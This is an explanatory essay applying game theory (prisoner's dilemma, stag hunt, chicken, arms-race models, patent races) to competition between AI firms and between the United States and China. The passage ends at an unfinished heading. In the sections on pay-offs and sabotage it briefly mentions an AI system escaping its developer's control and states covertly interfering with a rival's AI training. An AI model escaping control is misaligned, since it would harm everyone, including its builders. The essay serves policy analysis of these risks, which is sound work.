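# Pay-offs in the competition to develop AI, and when they make states and firms race

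## How pay-offs decide whether rivals race

The companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete with one another, and so do the governments of the countries where they work. All must decide how much speed to give up for precautions such as testing a system before release, guarding it against theft, and checking whether people can still control it. A developer that skimps on these can move faster and may get ahead of its rivals, but it may also cause an accident that hurts people who had no part in the decision. Racing means choosing speed over precaution, and restraint means slowing down or pausing development to take more precautions.

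A developer's gain from racing depends on what its rivals do, so whether to race is a problem for game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. People who write about AI disagree over which of the standard games, such as the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, fits the competition. The choice of game matters because in a prisoner's dilemma each side has reason to break an agreement to slow down even when it trusts the other to keep it, whereas in a stag hunt two sides that trust each other have no such reason.

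### The players and what they want

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them, which in the United States are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their obvious motive is profit. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. Martin argued in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the stock market's reaction puts strong pressure on the companies not to slow down, even if they sincerely want to.

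Yet both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form for firms that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Survival is also among the pay-offs. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concluded from the same prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that can improve itself.

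Among states, the United States and China matter most. A government may hope that AI will bring economic growth, military advantage, leverage over other countries and influence over technical standards. President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that, in the same month, fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for his coming meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

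These wants can conflict within one player. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

### Pay-offs, best replies and equilibria

A pay-off is what a player gains or loses from an outcome, including everything the player cares about. If a company's directors would hate to cause a disaster, that dislike is part of the company's pay-off, along with the revenue. So if conscience keeps a company from racing, its pay-offs favour restraint.

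The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, illustrates the other terms. Police hold two accomplices in separate rooms and offer each the chance to inform on the other. In the version in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and his partner serves ten years.

If his partner stays silent, a prisoner serves one year by staying silent too and goes free by talking. If his partner talks, he serves ten years by staying silent and five by talking. A player's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what the other does. Talking is the prisoner's best reply whatever his partner does, which makes it a dominant choice. The partner reasons in the same way, so both talk and serve five years when they could have served one. Their choices form an equilibrium, a set of choices from which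 no player gains by changing its own alone, though an equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND, an American research organisation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

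### A one-shot race to AGI

Seventy-five years later, RAND researchers applied the game to AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military value. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between developing AGI at an ordinary pace (restraint, in the terms used above) and developing it faster while neglecting to reduce risk (racing).

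Exactly one country reaches AGI first, and it receives A. The other receives B, which is also above zero because a country can adopt a technology it did not invent. The first-mover advantage is A − B. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

Finally, if either country races, both lose c. This covers misuse of the technology, loss of control over it and conflict between great powers. It is easiest to read c as an expected loss, on top of whatever danger the ordinary pace carries: a one per cent chance of losing 1,000 counts as 10. A country can then expect one of four pay-offs:

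- racing alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- mutual restraint: 0.5A + 0.5B
- mutual racing: 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- restraint alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c

When a country's rival shows restraint, the country's pay-off from racing minus its pay-off from restraint is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The product (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the reward for speed, which is the increase in the country's chance of coming first multiplied by the difference between the pay-offs for first and second place. Racing is the best reply to restraint only if this reward exceeds c.

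The best reply to racing depends on the pay-off from mutual racing minus the pay-off from restraint alone. Both include c, which cancels, leaving (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is positive as long as first place is worth more than second, so racing is always the best reply to racing in this model, however great the danger. The result depends entirely on the assumption that the full loss c follows once the rival races. A country that holds back then gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

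Racing is the dominant strategy when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If c is larger, each rival does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is to race or to show restraint.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that the reward for speed is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Suppose first that c is 10. The pay-off is then 66 for racing alone, 60 for mutual restraint, 50 for mutual racing and 34 for restraint alone. A country that races gets 66 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if its rival races. Both therefore race and end with 50, though mutual restraint would have given each of them 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is dominant although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A promise to hold back changes nothing, because a country does better by racing whether or not it believes its rival's promise.

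If c rises to 25 and nothing else changes, the pay-offs are 51 for racing alone, 60 for mutual restraint, 35 for mutual racing and 19 for restraint alone. A country whose rival holds back no longer wants to race, since it would get 51 instead of 60. If its rival races, it still wants to race, since it would get 35 instead of 19. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Other writers call it an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The last name comes from a parable of Rousseau's in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can desert the other to catch a rabbit.

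In the stag hunt example, a country that holds back gains 9 compared with racing if its rival also holds back (60 against 51), and loses 16 if the rival races (19 against 35). Restraint therefore has the higher expected pay-off only if the country puts the chance of its rival's restraint above 16 in 25, or 64 per cent. In general, that chance must exceed the reward for speed divided by c. A greater danger therefore lowers the trust needed for restraint, but a country that distrusts its rival enough will still race, even though it fears the outcome.

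According to Martin, the leading AI companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that its rivals will not take advantage. Taken literally, this describes a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it were certain that its rival had slowed down. Assurance would help only if it came with a penalty for cheating, which would change the pay-offs.

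The prisoner's dilemma can also become a stag hunt without a larger danger, if the first-mover advantage shrinks or racing does less to improve the odds. Suppose c is 10 again and B rises from 20 to 60, as might happen if the country in second place could quickly copy what the first had built. The pay-offs are then 78 for racing alone, 80 for mutual restraint, 70 for mutual racing and 62 for restraint alone. The first-mover advantage has halved, and the reward for speed has fallen to 8, which is less than c. The game is also a stag hunt if B stays at 20 but racing hardly improves the odds. With x at 0.45, for example, the reward for speed is only 4.

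### When the loss depends on how many race

Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer does as much damage as two, and they list this among the assumptions that later work might change. Suppose instead that each country loses 10 if one of them races and 30 if both do, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3 as before. The pay-off is still 66 for racing alone, 60 for mutual restraint and 34 for restraint alone, but it falls to 30 for mutual racing. A country whose rival races now does better to hold back.

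In a game of chicken, each country prefers to race alone but would rather give way than have both race. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. The game has two equilibria, and in each, one country races while the other gives way. Each country therefore wants to convince the other that it will never give way, but if neither does, they get the result that both rank last. W. W. Norton describes nuclear crises as the usual example.

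In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues do derive a game of chicken, but from different assumptions. They suppose that the cautious country is more likely to win, and that either second place has a higher pay-off than first or c is negative, so that haste does good. They dismiss these conditions as unrealistic. (The algebra in fact requires a negative c in every case.) The much more ordinary assumption that the loss grows when the second country joins in is enough to produce a game of chicken.

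Next, let the loss be 25 if one country races and 50 if both do. Racing alone then yields 51, mutual restraint 60, mutual racing 10 and restraint alone 19. Restraint is now dominant, so neither country needs a treaty or a promise to hold back. Each does better by holding back if its rival does, and also if its rival races, because joining in would add 25 to the loss and gain it only 16. The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes a similar but narrower game called Harmony, in which players would rather cooperate alone than defect alone. In the example here, each country would still rather race alone (51) than hold back alone (19).

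Two comparisons determine whether racing is the better choice in all these cases. If the rival is cautious, a player does better by racing when the reward for speed exceeds the loss that a lone racer causes. When the rival is already racing, the reward must exceed the further loss caused by a second racer. Bruns (2018) describes in general terms how changes in the way players rank the outcomes can produce the same progression, from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt and then to a game without conflict.

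Finally, suppose that speed brings both countries a net gain of 5 instead of a loss, perhaps because cures for diseases arrive sooner and the added danger is slight. Racing alone then yields 81, mutual racing 65, mutual restraint 60 and restraint alone 49. This is deadlock, in which racing is dominant and both countries prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues think a negative c, or net gain from speed, is implausible for AGI, but someone who believes that the danger is small and that each year of delay means more deaths would disagree.

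Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside because everybody races in both. Oye repeats a warning from Harrison Wagner, a fellow political scientist, that anyone who sees conflict should consider that the parties may have no common interest before asking why they failed to act on one. So the fact that two companies are racing at full speed doesn't prove that both would rather slow down.

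One can also make the opposite mistake by counting only the early gains. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock in any single round, where two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. But a player who is unsafe throughout risks losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent, both players do better by being safe.

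The table collects the examples. A is 100 and x is 0.3 in every row.

| Second place (B) and shared loss | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Restraint alone | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 20; loss of 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| B = 20; loss of 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt | Both hold back, or both race |
| B = 60; loss of 10 | 78 | 80 | 70 | 62 | Stag hunt | Both hold back, or both race |
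| B = 20; loss of 10 if one races, 30 if both do | 66 | 60 | 30 | 34 | Chicken | One races, the other holds back |
| B = 20; loss of 25 if one races, 50 if both do | 51 | 60 | 10 | 19 | Restraint is dominant | Both hold back |
| B = 20; gain of 5 | 81 | 60 | 65 | 49 | Deadlock | Both race |

The same two rivals could face any of these games. Changing a few figures is enough to move them from one row to another, even if they become no more aggressive or trusting. People who disagree about whether AI developers are bound to race therefore disagree mostly about quantities: how much more first place is worth than second, how much haste improves the odds of winning, how large the shared loss is, and how much a second racer adds to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this approach to a contest between two states over superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually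 every domain. Its model allows the costs of the race to outweigh the benefits of winning, and gives the cost thresholds at which racing or pausing comes to serve a state's own interest.

### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix's most obvious omission is time. Its countries choose once and simultaneously, while real developers revise their plans every few months and watch what others do. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version, in which the prospect of retaliation can sustain restraint. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, adds repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries.

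The matrix has two players, but more than two compete at the frontier of AI. Oye points out that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. Suppose four companies are in a stag hunt where restraint fails if even one of them races. Even if each of a company's three rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all three do is only about 73 per cent. States and companies are also players at the same time. The RAND model treats a country as one player that directs its companies, an assumption that fits badly with a president who wants speed and chief executives who ask for a slower pace.

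Real rivals are also unequal. In the matrix, two rivals who make the same choice have the same chance of winning, but in a real competition the leader starts ahead. One country may also gain more from first place, or be better able to push the risks onto others. Such differences can lead the two sides to rank the outcomes differently, and if even one of them prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, no agreement would benefit both.

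The loss is a fixed number in the pay-off matrix. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems. Some models reflect this by making the danger depend on the winner's precautions.

The matrix's most serious omission may be mistaken beliefs, since it assumes that both sides know the correct value of every quantity. Suppose one country puts the shared loss at 10 and the other puts it at 25, with B at 20. The first country then expects to do better by racing whatever the second does. The second would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival will race, so it races too. If the true loss is 25, each ends up with 35 when it could have had 60. Even if both countries correctly put the loss at 25, they will still race if each believes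 that the other puts it at 10.

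## The case that AI competition is an arms race between states

Many officials in Washington see AI as a contest between the United States and China in which coming second is dangerous. On this view, a country whose rival has much better AI could lose control of its computer networks, see its armed forces outclassed and perhaps find that its nuclear weapons no longer deter anyone. It might never catch up, because the leader could use its lead to hold everyone else back. A government that takes this possibility seriously must keep up whatever the consequences. Haste may cause accidents, but most would be easier to recover from than subjection to a rival, which could be permanent.

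In the model by Abraham and colleagues, B, the payoff to the country that comes second, is above zero. Someone who fears subjection would make it negative. In the stag hunt with A at 100, B at 20, x at 0.3 and a shared loss of 25, the reward for speed was 16. If B falls to −100, the reward rises to 40, which exceeds the loss, and racing becomes the dominant strategy. So a person can believe that AI is dangerous and still hold the arms-race view, as long as they think defeat would be bad enough.

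### What the two governments say

The Trump administration has turned this view into policy. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens with the president's statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. The White House also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment.

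The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, put the case more bluntly in a January memorandum, in which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend.) He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly board that could waive any requirement Congress had not written into law, and told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He said America had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*.

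Officials use the same argument against regulation at home. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects other examples. Vice President Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind in everything else, including military power.

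Chinese leaders describe the competition very differently. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control and urged countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" (China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). A month earlier, a foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked about the AI race said that contest and rivalry should not dominate the technology (Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). After China and the United States held talks on AI in September, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, called for "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026).

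These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing wants. A country that is behind has good reason to ask the leader to slow down, and Xi's complaint about security also fits China's objections to American controls on chip exports. China's State Council also set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Still, Xi said nothing in Shanghai like Hegseth's claim that speed matters more than alignment.

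### Richardson's equations

Scholars modelled arms races long before anyone applied the phrase to AI. One of the earliest models contains no pay-offs at all. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, developed it in the 1930s and set it out at length in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). If u and v are the armaments of two countries, they change over time as follows:

- du/dt = kv − αu + g
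- dv/dt = lu − βv + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, α and β measure how strongly the expense of its own arms restrains it, and g and h represent lasting grievances. Armaments level off in both countries if αβ is greater than kl, that is, if the restraint from expense outweighs the reaction to the rival. Suppose k and l are both 1, α and β are both 2, and g and h are both 10. Each country then ends with armaments of 10. If k and l both rise to 3, both countries arm without limit.

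Goodwill can make the outcome depend on how heavily armed the countries are at the start. If the reaction stays strong (k at 3 and α at 2) but goodwill replaces the grievance of 10, so that g is −10, two countries that both start with arms levels just above 10 will arm without limit, and two that start just below 10 will disarm completely.

Richardson applied his equations to the years before the First World War. He found that the annual increase in the two European alliances' military spending rose almost linearly with the level of spending, though he had only four data points. He said that the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The countries in his model don't make choices, so the equations don't show whether either would prefer mutual restraint. Rising military spending could come from a prisoner's dilemma or from deadlock, and so could rising American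 and Chinese spending on AI.

### The basic armament game

A simple game supplies the missing pay-offs. Two countries each decide whether to build a new weapon. Building costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take territory or concessions worth 2 from the other. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets 1 (the 2 it takes minus the cost) and the other gets −2. If both build, neither can take anything and each gets −1.

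If its rival holds back, a country gets 1 by building and 0 by not building. If its rival builds, it gets −1 by building and −2 by not building. Each country therefore does better to build whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both build and get −1, although they would have had the same balance and a pay-off of 0 if neither had built. The two countries' pay-offs add up to 0 if neither builds, −1 if one does and −2 if both do. Each weapon lowers the total by its cost of 1, because the 2 that a lone builder gains is taken from its rival.

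The game supposes that each country wants what the other has. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that want only to be safe can still end up arming against each other, because the steps one takes to protect itself make the other less safe. In the armament game, a state of this kind gains nothing by taking 2 from its neighbour. Building therefore leaves it with −1 whatever the neighbour does, but being left behind still leaves it with −2. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each state will hold back if it thinks the other more likely than not to do the same, and build otherwise.

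Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easy, a lone builder can take little, and in the original game building stops being worthwhile once a lone builder can take less than 1. If the two kinds of weapon look different, a peaceful state can buy the kind that threatens nobody, and its neighbours can see that it has. The dilemma is worst when a weapon favours the attacker and looks the same whether a peaceful or an aggressive state owns it.

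George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson argued in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) that an arms race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. The rivals may instead be in a stag hunt, a game of chicken or deadlock, and what would help depends on which game they are in.

### How fear of the rival can unravel restraint

Even a stag hunt between two mostly peaceful countries can end with both arming. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström study a game in which each country knows how costly a new weapon would be for itself but not for its rival. Each country would almost certainly prefer that neither armed, but there is a small chance that it would rather arm whatever its rival does.

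To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose each country's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A country that arms alone gains 5 before costs, and a country left behind loses 110. A country whose cost is below 5 will arm even if it is certain that its rival won't, and the rival has a 5 per cent chance of having a cost that low.

A country with a cost of 8 would not have armed against a rival it knew to be peaceful. Faced with a 5 per cent chance of losing 110, it does better to arm, as does every country with a cost below 10.25. The chance that the rival arms is therefore at least 10.25 per cent, so countries with costs up to about 16 also do better to arm, and then those with costs up to about 22. By the fifteenth step of this reasoning, every country arms. A country with a cost of 90 arms out of fear, though it would much prefer that neither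 had armed, and its rival very probably would too.

How far the unravelling goes depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If the loss is 60 instead of 110, the process stops when about 11 per cent of countries arm, and the rest hold back. So if both governments believe that second place would be a catastrophe, each has a reason to race and more reason to fear the other. Baliga and Sjöström also found that if the chance of facing a country that always arms is small enough, talking before the decision can make an arms race very unlikely, even though neither side has to tell the truth.

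Some evidence suggests that leaders misread their rivals in this way. During the Cold War, the psychologist Scott Plous asked United States senators to rate the possible outcomes of the nuclear arms race for their own country, and then as they thought Soviet leaders would rate them. The senators rated mutual disarmament as the best outcome for the United States, but thought Soviet leaders would most like to arm while the United States disarmed. In *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993), Plous argued that both superpowers preferred mutual disarmament and that each wrongly believed the other would rather have an advantage.

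Politicians have reason to give flattering answers about their own country's aims, so the senators' replies do not prove that they would have disarmed. Their belief about the Soviet side is more telling, because in a stag hunt such a belief is enough to make a country arm. American and Chinese statements about AI today show the same pattern. Hegseth describes the United States as waking up to its adversaries' arms race, and Xie describes China as preferring to cooperate. These statements could mean that the two governments misread each other or that one of them is lying.

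### Where AI fits the models and where it does not

With some variation, these models assume that weapons bring in no income and that one side's advantage is the other's loss. The race has no set end in these models, because either country can always add to its stock, and if both arm, they end up poorer and no safer.

Part of the AI competition fits this description well. The projects in the Department of War's memorandum include AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, and a scheme to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Such tools give an army an advantage only over an army that lacks them.

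AI also resembles Jervis's worst case. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A government that inspected its rival's systems closely enough to tell the two apart would learn the rival's military and economic secrets. So neither side can easily show that its AI is harmless.

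The greatest fear is that AI could give a state a disarming advantage, the ability to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks AI will not provide this. An attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off any network or deliver its warheads in some other way. Arbel and Tokson also point out that many of China's nuclear systems are neither networked nor easy to disrupt by cyberattack.

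If Fearon is right, the worst outcome for the country in second place is much less likely, and the case for racing whatever the consequences is much weaker. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume edited at RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, warns that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a disarming advantage might still attack first.

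Other features of AI do not fit the arms race model. Unlike a missile, an AI system can earn money. Suppose that each builder in the armament game also receives a civilian income of 3. A lone builder now gets 4. If both countries build, they get 2 each, which is better than the 0 each gets if neither builds, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes the game called deadlock. Such competition can make both countries richer, and a treaty that stopped it could deprive them of that income. The White House promises "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" from AI as well as security.

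The risk of accidents, by contrast, weakens the incentive to build. Unlike a missile, which harms its target, an AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm anyone, including the country that built it. Suppose each country that builds imposes an expected loss of 3 on both countries. If civilian income is still 3, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 5, neither country wants to build, even when its rival does.

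| What building brings | Neither builds | Builds alone | Rival builds alone | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weapon and income of 3 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 | Deadlock |
| Weapon, income of 3, loss of 3 to both per builder | 0 | 1 | −5 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weapon, income of 3, loss of 5 to both per builder | 0 | −1 | −7 | −8 | Restraint is dominant |

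The first and third rows are the same kind of game for different reasons. In the first, an ordinary arms race, states waste money on weapons that cancel each other out. In the third, building AI is profitable, and the waste comes from accidents. A cap on military AI would address the wasted spending but do little about accidents, which could just as well start with a civilian system.

Models in which a state decides how much to arm also fit AI poorly because private companies build the most capable systems. The Department of War relies on commercial AI models and on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment. Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which would have been unnecessary if developers and the military always wanted the same thing. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) noted that the heads of Anthropic,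 OpenAI and xAI have called for slower development at the frontier. A government could take control of its companies, which would make the country behave more like the single player in the arms race models. So far the American government has mostly removed obstacles for companies and bought their products.

Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that officials are creating the arms race by talking about one. Each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response, which seems to confirm that the race was real. This is the security dilemma. The argument is persuasive about fear, but it explains less of the companies' behaviour, since they would compete for customers even if no politician had ever mentioned China.

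### Threats of sabotage

A country that fears coming second can sabotage its rival's project instead of racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat. It calls the system mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through superintelligence, others sabotage its project, perhaps starting by covertly interfering with the training of its AI systems and going as far as physically attacking data centres.

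Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system itself threatens everyone. They think that states are already roughly in this situation, and that governments should make it more stable.

The threat makes racing alone less rewarding. Suppose that, in the original armament game, a country can see its rival begin to build and has a 75 per cent chance of destroying the project before it is finished. A country that builds alone then has a 25 per cent chance of getting 1 and a 75 per cent chance of wasting its outlay of 1. Its expected pay-off is −0.5, so it does better to hold back.

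That works only if the builder believes the threat. A country that does nothing while its rival builds gets −2. If it attacks, it still has a one-in-four chance of losing 2, an expected loss of 0.5, plus any further losses from the attack itself and from retaliation. Attacking is therefore better than doing nothing if those further losses are less than 1.5. But the country could instead build its own weapon and get −1. Attacking is better than that only if the further losses are less than 0.5, so a country that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a war.

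In Root's model of the United States and China, each country sabotages the other in equilibrium when there is no deterrence, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The prospect of "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might make possible, strengthens the incentive to sabotage.

The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing only if the state expects to be spared when it holds back. Otherwise, sabotage is just another form of hostility. Where sabotage requires few resources and is hard to trace, a state may be tempted to use it even against a cautious rival, whose caution then does not protect it.

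Critics doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates objections from a paper he wrote with two RAND colleagues, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. In his view, each side would be almost paranoid about the other and ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

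Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because MAIM depends on a readiness to strike first. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate even after suffering a first strike, so neither gained by striking first.

Some of these objections have replies. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), notes that computing power is currently centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. A threat can also deter without a clear threshold. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A country could also start with minor cyberattacks, which would show its rival where the limits were before anyone launched a missile.

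Delaney nevertheless gives the whole scheme only about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI development by six months or more. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would cause a serious delay by sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how several steps can each be fairly likely and yet be unlikely to all happen. In the armament game, a one-in-four chance of successful sabotage would leave a lone builder with an expected pay-off of 0.5, so it would build anyway.

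The proposal would also make better security look like preparation for a race, even if its purpose is only to stop theft. Delaney points out that a government that wanted MAIM to work would put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and disrupt it at little risk to life. A government that wanted to race would instead harden its data centres against attack.

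Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and protect their infrastructure well enough that neither could hope to cripple the other. His plan would make war less attractive but do less to slow the competition, because he also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

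## The case that AI competition is an innovation race between firms

Frontier AI companies compete for customers and revenue by making better products, as drug companies and chip makers do. Like countries in an arms race, two firms that hurry to make a better product waste money by duplicating some of each other's work, but they end up with a product that people want, and rivalry usually lowers its price. On this view, competition over AI is mostly good for the public, and people who call it an arms race are worrying about an ordinary market.

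The argument holds even if companies care only about profit. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that firms innovate because a new product earns monopoly profits until rivals imitate or overtake it. If nobody gained by coming first, fewer firms would pay for the research.

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) defines the incentive to innovate as how much more profit a firm can earn by investing in research than by not investing. Some of that gain may come at a rival's expense, so firms in a race can have reason to move faster than is good for them as a group.

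### Why firms can spend too much on coming first

The basic model comes from *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979). Several identical firms seek the same discovery. Each makes one investment at the start, which determines its rate of success per year. The first to succeed wins a prize worth V, and the others get nothing. If there are two firms with rates h₁ and h₂, firm 1 wins with probability h₁/(h₁ + h₂). If the interest rate is r, firm 1's expected prize in today's money is h₁V/(r + h₁ + h₂), and its expected profit is that amount minus its investment.

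Suppose two firms are racing for a prize of 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent and each firm has a success rate of 10 per cent a year. Leaving aside what the firms have already spent, each firm's expected prize is worth 40 today. If one firm spends 10 to double its success rate, its expected prize rises to 57 and its rival's falls to 29. The firm gains 17, but 11 of that comes from its rival. The two firms together gain less than 6, because the discovery arrives sooner, and this is less than the 10 spent.

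The rival can do the same. If both double their rates, each expects 34 after the extra cost. Each firm does better by doubling its rate, whether the other stays slow (47 instead of 40) or speeds up (34 instead of 29). But when both double, each does worse than if neither had (34 instead of 40), so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Customers may still benefit, because the expected wait for the discovery drops from five years to two and a half. If the discovery is worth 200 to customers beyond what they pay for it, getting it sooner is worth about 18 to them, while the two firms together lose 11. The extra speed benefits society as a whole if the discovery is worth more than 125 to customers beyond what they pay.

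Loury found that when the prize equals the benefit to society, so that customers get nothing extra, each firm invests too much and too many firms enter. He also found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning is lower, but that the discovery still comes earlier. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980.

In the same year, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reached a different result by changing one assumption. In their model, firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. An extra rival makes each firm work faster, because it lowers what a firm can expect from a race that is still undecided and so makes winning at once more attractive. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sketched a version in which firms buy laboratories in advance and also pay researchers as they go, and found that an extra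 rival could raise or lower spending. AI developers likewise commit money to data centres in advance and then pay for staff and electricity, so we can't infer from these models whether the remaining AI companies would spend less if one of them dropped out.

### Whether the incumbent or the challenger has more to gain

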